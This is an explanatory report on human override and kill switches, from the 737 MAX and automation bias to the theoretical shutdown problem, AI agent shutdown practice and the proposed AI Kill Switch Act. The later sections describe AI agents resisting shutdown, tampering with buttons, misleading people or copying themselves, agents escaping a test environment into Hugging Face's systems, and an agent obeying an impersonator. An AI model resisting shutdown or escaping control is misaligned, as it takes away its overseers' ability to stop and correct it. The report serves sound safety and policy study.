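The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, two days after China, and allowed it to fly again in November 2020. Before then, an independent board of technical experts reviewed the redesign. Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a faulty reading. It can no longer move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the control column. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the MAX again.

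The table compares these remedies with what the two halves of the proposal would probably have produced.

| Remedy | A rule requiring an off switch | Testing by an outside laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | No | Likely, if the laboratory simulated a failed sensor |
| One activation only | Only if an override had to last until someone reset it | Likely, from the same test |
| A limit that pilots can overcome | Only if the rule covered recovery after the stop | Likely, if it tested the worst case |
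| Simulator training | No | Only if the certificate set conditions for users |

The MAX already had an off switch, so a rule that only required one would have changed nothing. A rule requiring a safe state after shutoff would have required a test of whether pilots could restore level flight after using the cutout switches at high speed with the stabiliser far out of position. That test could have exposed the problem with the hand wheel before the aircraft entered service.

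The case for an independent laboratory is stronger, provided that the laboratory chooses which faults to test. Boeing's analysis counted the pilots as a second layer of protection. Without them, MCAS would have failed the single-fault rule that applies to a washing machine's door lock. A laboratory that accepted Boeing's hazard class and the FAA's assumption about reaction times would probably have passed the aircraft too.

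### The 2020 reform and delegation since

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but limited it. The FAA may not delegate a finding of compliance for critical features of an airliner's design until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. The FAA must also approve each employee who acts for it inside the company, and supervisors who put improper pressure on those employees face civil penalties.

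The law also requires a manufacturer to tell the FAA about any system, such as MCAS, that can change an airliner's flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, including how the system works and how it can fail. Neither an off-switch rule nor a laboratory would have created this duty, although a laboratory would need the same information to do its job.

An expert panel required by the act reported on Boeing in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganised its delegated staff in a way that made interference and retaliation less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

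In 2019 the FAA took over issuing the final certificate for each new MAX. This certificate confirms that the individual aircraft is fit to fly and is separate from approval of the design. In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with Boeing and FAA staff alternating weeks.

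## Do people use an override in time, and use it well?

None of the three 737 MAX crews who faced a faulty MCAS reacted as Boeing had assumed. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had explained more than thirty years before the aircraft entered service why people find it so hard to take over when automation fails.

### The job that automation leaves behind

Designers automate the parts of a job they understand well. The operator keeps the parts nobody could work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, that taking away the easy part of the work can make the difficult part harder.

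An operator who once ran a plant by hand but now only monitors it loses the feel for how much and how early to adjust the controls. When taking over, the operator may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. It is then hard to tell whether the original fault or the corrections are causing the swings. A takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so it requires more skill than normal running, even though the operator's skill has declined.

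The operator also lacks an up-to-date understanding of the process. People who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a sense of what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a computer within seconds has no time to do this.

Laboratory studies have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A good control system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the system no longer can.

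Bainbridge advises automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. If the process can safely keep running for several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong and shut it down by hand. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the possible harm is unacceptable, they should not build the process. Anyone who may have to take over needs regular practice at the controls or in a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice from real faults.

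### How quickly people take over

Researchers have timed takeovers most thoroughly in cars. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) put 26 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself at motorway speed and prompted them to take back control. With no emergency to hurry them, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and about 800 metres in the longer one.

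People react faster when the situation is urgent. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, although the averages in individual experiments ranged from less than a second to almost 20. Drivers were slower with a device in their hands or their eyes on another task. They were faster if the warning used sound or vibration, and if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. These times generally measure how long drivers took to first move the wheel or pedals, and that first movement may be a mistake. A designer who allowed three seconds because the average driver needs 2.7 would leave many drivers without enough time.

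People can also have plenty of time and still not act. A landing approach is "unstable" if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before touchdown. Airlines require pilots to abandon such an approach and climb away, which is called a go-around. Perez, citing a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project, reports that pilots do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches. They would be overriding their own plan rather than a computer, but they have the training, the controls and a clear rule. Most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, which probably teaches pilots that they can ignore the rule. According to Perez, the aviation industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

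Human failures matter for the safety integrity levels that engineers assign to emergency stops, because those levels rate the equipment and leave out the person. If the person fails to act in time with probability p, and the switch fails with probability q, then:

probability that the machine keeps running = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

An override that someone must press fails if either the person or the switch fails. If the person fails 1 time in 10 and the switch 1 time in 1,000, the override fails slightly more than 1 time in 10 (1 − 0.9 × 0.999), and a switch ten times as reliable would barely change that. The figure for the person is realistic, since engineers who analyse chemical plants commonly assume that a trained operator will fail to respond correctly to 1 alarm in 10. A law that required a better switch but ignored the user would therefore do little to make such an override more reliable.

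### Accepting a wrong answer

An attentive supervisor may still trust the machine too much. This is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or action when you should have used your own judgement to correct it.

Wang and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to look for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans, with and without help from an AI program. Bauer reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with the program's help. The clinicians were still more accurate with the program than without it, so the study does not support removing the program. It shows that the clinicians were a weak check on the program's mistakes.

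*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of how experience affects radiologists' ability to reject wrong suggestions from a computer. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%. The researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, so these figures do not show how often a real product would mislead a radiologist at work.

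Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors, all with some AI training. Those who received flawed advice from a language model scored 14 percentage points lower than those who received sound advice. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse.

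All three experiments studied software that only gives advice, which the proposal doesn't cover. The bias is likely to do more damage with automated control, because a control system carries on if its supervisor does nothing, while a doctor has to enter a diagnosis whatever the computer suggests. AHRQ, the US government's health-care research agency, also warns that people monitor automation less well when it is highly reliable.

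### A red button on an escalator

People can fail to use an override even when the danger is visible and using it takes no skill. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. About twelve people walked past before somebody called the emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after the fall, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on, but nobody pressed the marked stop button. The escalator ran until a transit employee stopped it at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

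Indifference is only part of the explanation, since some passers-by tried to help. Perez also cites a study of security-camera footage from several countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The people who pulled at McCluskey may not have noticed the button, or may not have known they were allowed to use it.

The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to press the button in an emergency. In July 2026 the same escalator caught another rider's clothing, and this time someone stopped it within about two minutes. The rider just ahead pressed the button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), and the rider who was caught hurt a hand. Passers-by had also used a stop button in June, when an escalator in neighbouring Cambridge caught someone's loose clothing and trapped them. The City of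 Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports that firefighters and transit officials freed that person unhurt.

The campaign and the news coverage may well have made the difference, but three accidents are too few to be sure, and in July help was also a step or two away. The button at Davis station had not changed, so an inspection of the equipment alone would have had the same result in February and in July.

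### When people should leave the machine alone

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on a collision course near Überlingen, a town in southern Germany. A single air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while maintenance limited the radar and telephone systems. With less than a minute left, the controller noticed the conflict and told the Russian crew to descend.

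Each aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system, and the two systems coordinated by radio which aircraft should climb and which should descend. Seconds after the controller told the Russian crew to descend, the systems issued commands for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew followed their system, but the Russian crew followed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

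The controller could not see the instructions the pilots had received from their collision-avoidance systems. German investigators found that the rules on whom to obey were incomplete and partly contradictory, so it would be unfair to blame the collision on the Russian crew's judgement alone. International rules now require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller says otherwise.

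The collision-avoidance systems only gave instructions, and the pilots did the flying, but the accident shows a danger that would be even greater with software that acts by itself. When machines coordinate, a person who overrides one can make another's correct action deadly. An override in such a system has to reach every machine involved, or the person using it has to know what the others are about to do.

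The US Air Force has gone further and lets software take the controls from a pilot. Since 2014 it has fitted F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If the pilot has not pulled up by almost the last possible moment, the system rolls the aircraft upright and climbs, then hands back control. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the F-16 went into a steep dive. An instructor in another aircraft was shouting at the student to recover when the system pulled the F-16 out. An override would not have helped, because the only person who could use it was unconscious.

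By 2021 the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. An alert pilot might have recovered unaided in some of those cases, but flight data from each one shows how close the aircraft came to the ground. The engineers made the system wait so long because interrupting ordinary low flying would have annoyed pilots, who might then have switched it off. Pilots can still override it.

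MCAS also moved an aircraft without a command from the pilot, which led to two crashes. The F-16 system has an easier task because climbing away from the ground is almost always safe, even when it is unnecessary. Pushing an airliner's nose down is safe only if the aircraft is close to a stall. A law could reasonably let software overrule a person where a mistaken intervention would do little harm, and require much stronger evidence where a mistake could kill.

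### Stops in 1,213 AI incidents

Perez's incident study gives a rough idea of how often people leave a stop unused, which individual accidents cannot show. In the study, 972 of 1,213 AI systems (80%) kept running without a stop. Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. For example, Perez counted no stop for a security robot that ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol, although the mall withdrew its robots within days.

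Of the 241 stops, 32 were built-in technical stops, the rarest kind. The other 209 came from an organisation's decision. Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and a platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34.

A stop was available but unused in 340 cases, in addition to the 632 that lacked the legal authority or the technology for one. The table divides the incidents by how independently the system acted. The number of unused stops at each level follows from Perez's other figures by subtraction.

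| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Perez's agentic category covers systems that act over several steps with little supervision, including self-driving cars and patrolling robots. It leaves out simple reactive controls such as automatic emergency braking, which the proposal would cover.

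People left an available stop unused in 47 of the 82 agentic incidents that nobody stopped (57%), compared with 26% for non-agentic systems. "Available" here includes a regulator's unused legal power as well as a switch within reach, so not all 47 cases involve someone failing to press a button. A duty to build in a stop would have addressed at most the other 35 incidents. When agentic systems had no stop, it was usually because the technology was missing.

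There is a similar technical gap for physical harm. In the 64 cases of physical harm where a stop was absent, the technology was missing in 51, or 80%, compared with between 8% and 17% for informational, economic and societal harm. However, 18 of the 51 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice, and so provide little evidence about machines that move.

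How a case is classified matters a great deal, as one of Perez's own examples shows. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in Florida, killing the driver. Perez classed this as a case of missing technology, because the car could not detect the hazard. Insurance Journal's *How to Make Self-Driving Cars Safer on Roads with Humans* reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed over-reliance on the automation and inattention to the road. Because the driver had a brake pedal, someone studying overrides could just as well count the crash as a case where a stop was available but unused.

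The table's overall pattern is more trustworthy than its exact numbers. The two language models that classified the reports agreed on whether the AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Perez notes that kappa looks low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five. No agreement figure exists for the choice between missing authority and missing technology, and the models were less reliable in judging how autonomous a system was.

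The database also collects reports of things that went wrong, so it may miss cases where somebody switched a system off before it hurt anyone. The 80% figure therefore describes reported incidents and can't be used as a failure rate for off switches.

### Does a duty of human oversight make systems safer?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise software used by public bodies. He argued that people cannot do most of what the policies require of them, and that the policies still make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency that buys an unreliable program can answer its critics by pointing to the official who is allowed to overrule it. That official may also be blamed when the program fails.

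Green was writing about government decisions, many of them based on software that only advises. The argument applies equally to automated control, because Boeing relied on its pilots in the same way when it classed an MCAS failure as a moderate hazard. If a law on off switches let makers treat the person at the switch as a safeguard without evidence that people can fill that role, it would repeat Boeing's mistake on a larger scale.

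The usual reply is that people supervise machines badly because designers give them poor tools, and that this can change. The driving experiments support this: drivers took over faster when they were alerted by a sound or a vibration, and when they had taken over before. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body in the United States, has asked for displays that keep drivers aware of what the car is doing, and for training that continues after the sale, because software updates change the car. RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* quotes the radiologist study's lead author, who suggests showing users how likely each answer is to be right and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions.

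*Check the box!* studied people using software that preselects job applicants and found that how thoroughly they checked its output affected the quality of their decisions. It also found early evidence that the organisation of the work and the design of the program matter. Another approach is to hide the computer's weakest suggestions. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* simulated this and found that people working with the filtered suggestions could do better than people working alone, but that showing every suggestion was best when the AI was better than the person. Because the human decisions were also simulated, real clinicians might respond differently.

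The evidence for these remedies is still thin. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that earlier reviews mostly recommended remedies without compiling evidence of how well they worked. The trial with AI-trained doctors also gives reason not to rely on training alone.

Green's own solution allows for better design. Before using a system, an agency would have to show evidence that people can supervise it and submit the plan for public approval. For automated control, the maker could run trials in which ordinary users face a realistic fault without warning, including the false readings and competing alarms that Boeing left out of its simulator tests. The trials should measure the share of users who reach a safe state in time, since an average response time would hide the slowest users. If too few succeed, the maker would have to add an automatic response or limit what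 the system may do.

Such a trial tests people who have recently learned to use the system. If Bainbridge was right that skills fade without practice, the same people would do worse after two years without a fault, so the trial would have to include users who have gone that long without using the override.

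## Does an off switch work on AI agents?

A person who presses the right button in time may still fail to stop an AI agent, because the agent's work is spread over several companies' systems and parts of it can continue after a stop. Unlike a household appliance, an agent that pursues a goal may also have a reason to avoid being shut down.

### Payments that go out after the agent has stopped

Suppose a small company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. On Monday the agent schedules 40 payments with the company's bank for Friday. On Wednesday the bookkeeper notices that the agent has misread some invoices. The table shows what each way of stopping it would achieve.

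| What the bookkeeper does | What ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the agent's app | Work in that session | Tasks running on remote servers, and the payments |
| Has the model's provider block the account | The model's output | Ordinary programs the agent has set up, and the payments |
| Revokes the agent's access to the bank | New orders to the bank | Payments the bank has already accepted |
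| Cancels the payments at the bank | Payments not yet sent | Anything the agent is doing through other services |

The order matters too. If the bookkeeper cancels the payments while the agent still has access to the bank, the agent may find the bills unpaid and schedule them again. It is safer to revoke the access first, then cancel the payments, and then look for anything else the agent has started.

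*Human Control* (2023) defines the shutdown problem mathematically in a way that allows for this. A shutdown, as defined there, covers the system and any subagents, and is separate from the agent's decision to obey. The agent in the example could obey the bookkeeper immediately, and the bank would still send the money on Friday.

The bookkeeper can at least reach most of the controls. In the larger systems Perez describes, the developer, the company using the agent and the operator of the servers can each stop only part of the system. Buyers may also struggle to find out in advance what they could stop. Perez cites a review of thirty AI agents on the market, which found that most developers disclosed almost nothing about oversight or stop features.

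An agent may also obey a stop command from the wrong person. In a case that Perez recounts, a stranger changed their display name to match an agent owner's and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to the stranger. An escalator's stop button needs no password because only people nearby can press it, but a stop command sent over the internet needs a check on who sent it.

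### The off-switch game

An AI agent can resist a shutdown without having a survival instinct, because staying on helps it finish almost any task. For example, an agent told to fetch coffee cannot fetch it while switched off. Researchers in this field say that an agent "prefers" an outcome if it reliably chooses that outcome, whether or not it has anything like feelings.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine would have reason to leave its switch alone. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human is U, and it has three options:

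1. It can act at once, bypassing the human. The result is worth U.
2. It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
3. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A human with perfect judgement would allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot does better by leaving the switch working, because the human's decision gives it information it lacked.

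Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e:

value of waiting = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Waiting for the human is worth 6 − 10e, where e is the chance that the human decides wrongly, and acting at once is worth 2. The robot therefore does better to wait only if e is below 0.4. If the human decided by tossing a coin, e would be 0.5 and waiting would be worth only 1, so the robot would do better to bypass the switch.

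The more confident a robot is that its action is good, the lower the human's error rate must be for waiting to be the better choice. If p is the probability that the action is good and e is the probability that the human judges it wrongly, acting at once has an expected value of 20p − 10 and waiting has an expected value of 10p − 10e. Waiting is therefore better only if e is less than 1 − p.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Waiting is better if the human errs |
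|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | Less than 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | Less than 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | Less than 1% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never |

A robot gains by waiting for a human's decision only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of its own error rate. If the human errs 1 time in 10, the rate engineers use for trained operators in alarm calculations, a robot that is 90% confident in its action gains nothing by waiting.

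In general, a robot never loses by waiting for a human who always judges correctly, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out well or badly. A robot that is certain of the action's value has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. Sometimes that is the right design. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch. But a robot with the wrong goal may be just as certain.

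*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to a human who communicates preferences to the robot but does not always act on them rationally. It proves that the robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. The paper warns against building agents on machine-learning models that do not account for their own uncertainty.

Designers can't solve the problem by making every robot uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more as the number of possible actions grows. Their game also covers only a single decision, in which the human is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself, and an AI agent with a web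 browser has many other sources.

### What repeated stops teach a machine

Some machines learn by trial and error, repeating whatever earns them a reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong ask how to keep such a machine from learning to avoid interruptions. They imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, and it earns nothing. Carrying boxes in then earns about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wants the boxes brought in.

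Orseau and Armstrong's solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as part of the task it is learning. They call a machine safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Q-learning, a common learning method, does not teach a robot to avoid interruptions, because it values each action by the best move the robot could make next. Another method, Sarsa, uses the move the robot actually makes next, even if a person forced it, so the robot learns to avoid interruptions. A small change to Sarsa's calculation fixes this.

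The proofs for these two methods assume that the designers chose the right rewards, that the world is finite, that the robot can always get from any situation to any other, and that it keeps trying every possible action. The guarantee applies only in the long run. Early on, the robot has to ignore some stop commands so that it can explore enough, though its chance of obeying rises towards certainty over time. An emergency stop that meets ISO's standard, by contrast, has to work every time.

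Orseau and Armstrong did not establish whether designers could make policy-search methods safely interruptible. These methods adjust a machine's behaviour directly, without first estimating the value of each action, and developers now use such methods to train many language models. Safe interruptibility also removes only one cause of resistance to shutdown, the habit a machine picks up from past interruptions. A capable agent that has never been shut down might still work out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task.

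### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. The first theorem shows that the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which it stays on, and to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which it shuts down. The proof makes six assumptions about the agent:

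- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are consistent, so if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It favours a higher chance of the outcome it prefers.
- It does not care how probability is divided between outcomes that it ranks equally.
- It has no objection to tampering with the button as such.

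The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually prefer one outcome or the other. The theorem keeps the first two assumptions and adds that the agent can compare any two options. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of equal length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them, so it has something to gain from influencing the button in at least 30.

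The third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to prevent a shutdown. It makes the same assumptions as the second theorem, and also assumes that the agent judges a run only by what it achieves at each step and when the shutdown comes. An agent patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the next step to 50 facts now would give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from getting the 101. More patient agents would give up more. Patience also makes an agent useful, so designers cannot simply remove it.

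Designers can be sure that an agent will not tamper with its button only if they make at least one of the assumptions false. Thornley doubts that the obvious choice, training the agent not to tamper, would be enough, because an agent could also mislead people, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the real one. Training against the known tricks might not prevent new ones.

An agent's aversion to tampering might also be too weak. If it loses 100 points for tampering, it will still tamper to gain 101. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets the requirement that blocking a shutdown always be the worse choice. As Perez explains, no ordinary scale of points can guarantee this, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. The designer would have to rank the stop command above every other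 goal.

Perez also describes a proposal by Vincent Conitzer to build an agent whose main goal is to be off. An agent too weak to achieve that goal would do its assigned work as a second-best option, while one powerful enough to escape its limits would shut itself down. The scheme protects people only if developers then stop building stronger systems.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the theorems prove less than they seem. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to stay on until someone asks it to stop, because the request is evidence that carrying on would do harm. An agent that respects people's wishes would also object to tampering after such a request, so the last of the six assumptions would no longer hold.

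That is a good answer to the claim Thorstad is addressing, that AI agents would resist shutdown even when they were about to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The case for a law on payment agents requires only the weaker claim that some agents sometimes resist shutdown, and Thorstad accepts that there is some evidence for it.

Thorstad also warns that the remedies can make agents less useful. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to be neutral about whether a run is short or long. In one of Thorstad's examples, a game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent often learns to press the button and collect both coins on the board, whereas a fully neutral one does so only half the time. The neutral agent would still press the button only half the time if the longer game offered a thousand coins.

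### Outside the theory

Researchers have observed AI systems resisting shutdown in tests, although clearer instructions sometimes removed the behaviour.

In July 2026, the month members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

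This was a failure of containment, not a case of an agent refusing an order to stop. But it shows that the company running an agent may not be the first to know that the agent needs to be stopped. Hugging Face could protect its own systems but could not have switched off agents whose owner it did not know.

### Stopping an agent from outside

None of the theoretical work offers a reliable way to make a capable agent accept a shutdown. Perez concludes that a stop has to rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or bypass. For the payment agent, the power to revoke its bank access therefore belongs in an account that the agent cannot open, and the agent must be unable to issue itself a new password. Because control is often divided, each company that runs part of a system needs its own stop and a way to tell the others that it has used it.

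Limits on irreversible actions reduce the harm an agent can do before anyone stops it. OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance for software, recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task requires and having a person approve consequential actions. A spending limit puts a ceiling on the loss:

largest loss = daily limit × days until someone stops the agent

With a limit of $5,000 a day and a bookkeeper who checks every two days, the agent can lose at most about $10,000 between checks. The bank has to enforce the limit, since an agent might ignore one that exists only in its instructions.

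Limits on single actions can miss an agent that drifts from its task in small steps that each look reasonable. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average between three and four steps before they happened. A monitor that could also pause the agent would act sooner than most supervisors, but would sometimes interrupt useful work.

The last requirement is a plan for unfinished tasks. The company needs a list of everything the agent has scheduled or delegated, stored where the agent cannot change it. It also has to decide in advance which tasks to cancel, which to complete and which to give to a person. For example, wages should probably still go out on Friday, but payments based on the misread invoices should not.

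Orseau and Armstrong raise a related problem with planned stops, such as an hour of maintenance at 2 a.m. every night. An agent that knows about the stop can bring its work to a sensible point first, but they think getting it to do so may need a completely different solution from theirs. Advance notice also gives an agent time to get round the stop, so an emergency plan should work without the agent's help.

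### Is resistance too rare to matter?

Of the 1,213 incidents in Perez's study, only two involved a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022, a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it in San Francisco. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither system disabled an off switch. A critic could fairly say that theorems and laboratory tests do not justify imposing costs on every maker of AI agents.

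Perez's data end in May 2026, before the Hugging Face incident, and only about a tenth of the cases involved agents, so they provide little evidence of how the newest agents behave. Perez also cites Joseph Carlsmith's argument that more capable systems may seek power only in ways that people would not detect, so the absence of incidents might not show that the systems are safe. That is possible, but it is a weak basis for a law because no safety record, however good, could count against it.

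A better reply is that most of the measures that would stop a resisting agent also stop one that is merely wrong, so the case for them does not depend on how common resistance is. Knight Capital's trading software was faulty but did not resist. The bookkeeper's 40 payments would go out on Friday even if the agent had obeyed every command.

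## Should governments be able to order powerful AI models switched off?

The bookkeeper in the payment example can stop one AI agent, but the model behind it keeps running for every other customer. The company that runs the model can stop it for everyone, and a government may be able to order the company to do so. Politicians call all of these a kill switch, whether they stop one agent or the whole model.

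| Who holds the switch | What it can stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The user | That user's own agent or machine | Other people's agents keep running |
| The company that runs the model | The model on the company's servers, for one customer or for all | Copies on other people's computers keep running |
| The government | Whatever the company can stop | Officials must know which company to order, and the company must be able to obey |

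A government would normally switch off an AI model by ordering a company to do it, so whether the shutdown works depends on what the company has built. This is a weakness in South Korea's law, which lets officials request a shutdown but does not require companies to prepare for one.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop their most powerful models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do it.

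The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If renting an AI chip cost $2 an hour, that sum would pay for 10,000 chips for about seven months. A system that cost $150 million to develop would fall below the threshold if rental prices halved, but the Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could correct for this.

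The company must also offer the system to others, and it and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. These tests leave out nearly all the software in the appliance proposal, including autopilots, factory robots and trading programs like Knight Capital's.

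A covered company would need the technical ability to do four things:

1. Stop inference, the process by which a trained model produces output.
2. End users' access to the model.
3. Suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky.
4. Shut the model down.

The bill does not explain how shutting a model down differs from stopping inference. The third ability would probably be used most, since it can stop one dangerous customer without affecting the rest.

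The Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that rely on it to a backup system or an earlier version. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the bill would establish this graduated response, but the bill's text requires the Secretary only to consider it.

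Before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and decide that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these events would count, if it happened outside testing:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
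- Concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second event requires any harm, and the fourth could cover many ordinary malfunctions. But the power is narrow in another way, because the Secretary could use it only after an incident had happened. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, praised it for letting the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe. That phrase appears in the bill only in the clause on graduated measures.

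An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's operating records and its weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. It would also have to warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed the order. The Secretary would then check that it had, for instance by inspecting the site, and report to Congress.

| Step | Deadline |
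|---|---|
| Secretary issues rules on the four abilities | 90 days after the bill becomes law |
| Secretary publishes voluntary standards for shutting models down | 180 days after the bill becomes law |
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider an order | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary answers | 5 days after the request; silence counts as a refusal |
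| Company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

An order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered it. The bill sets no maximum time for completing the shutdown, whereas American law requires a lawn mower's blade to stop within three seconds.

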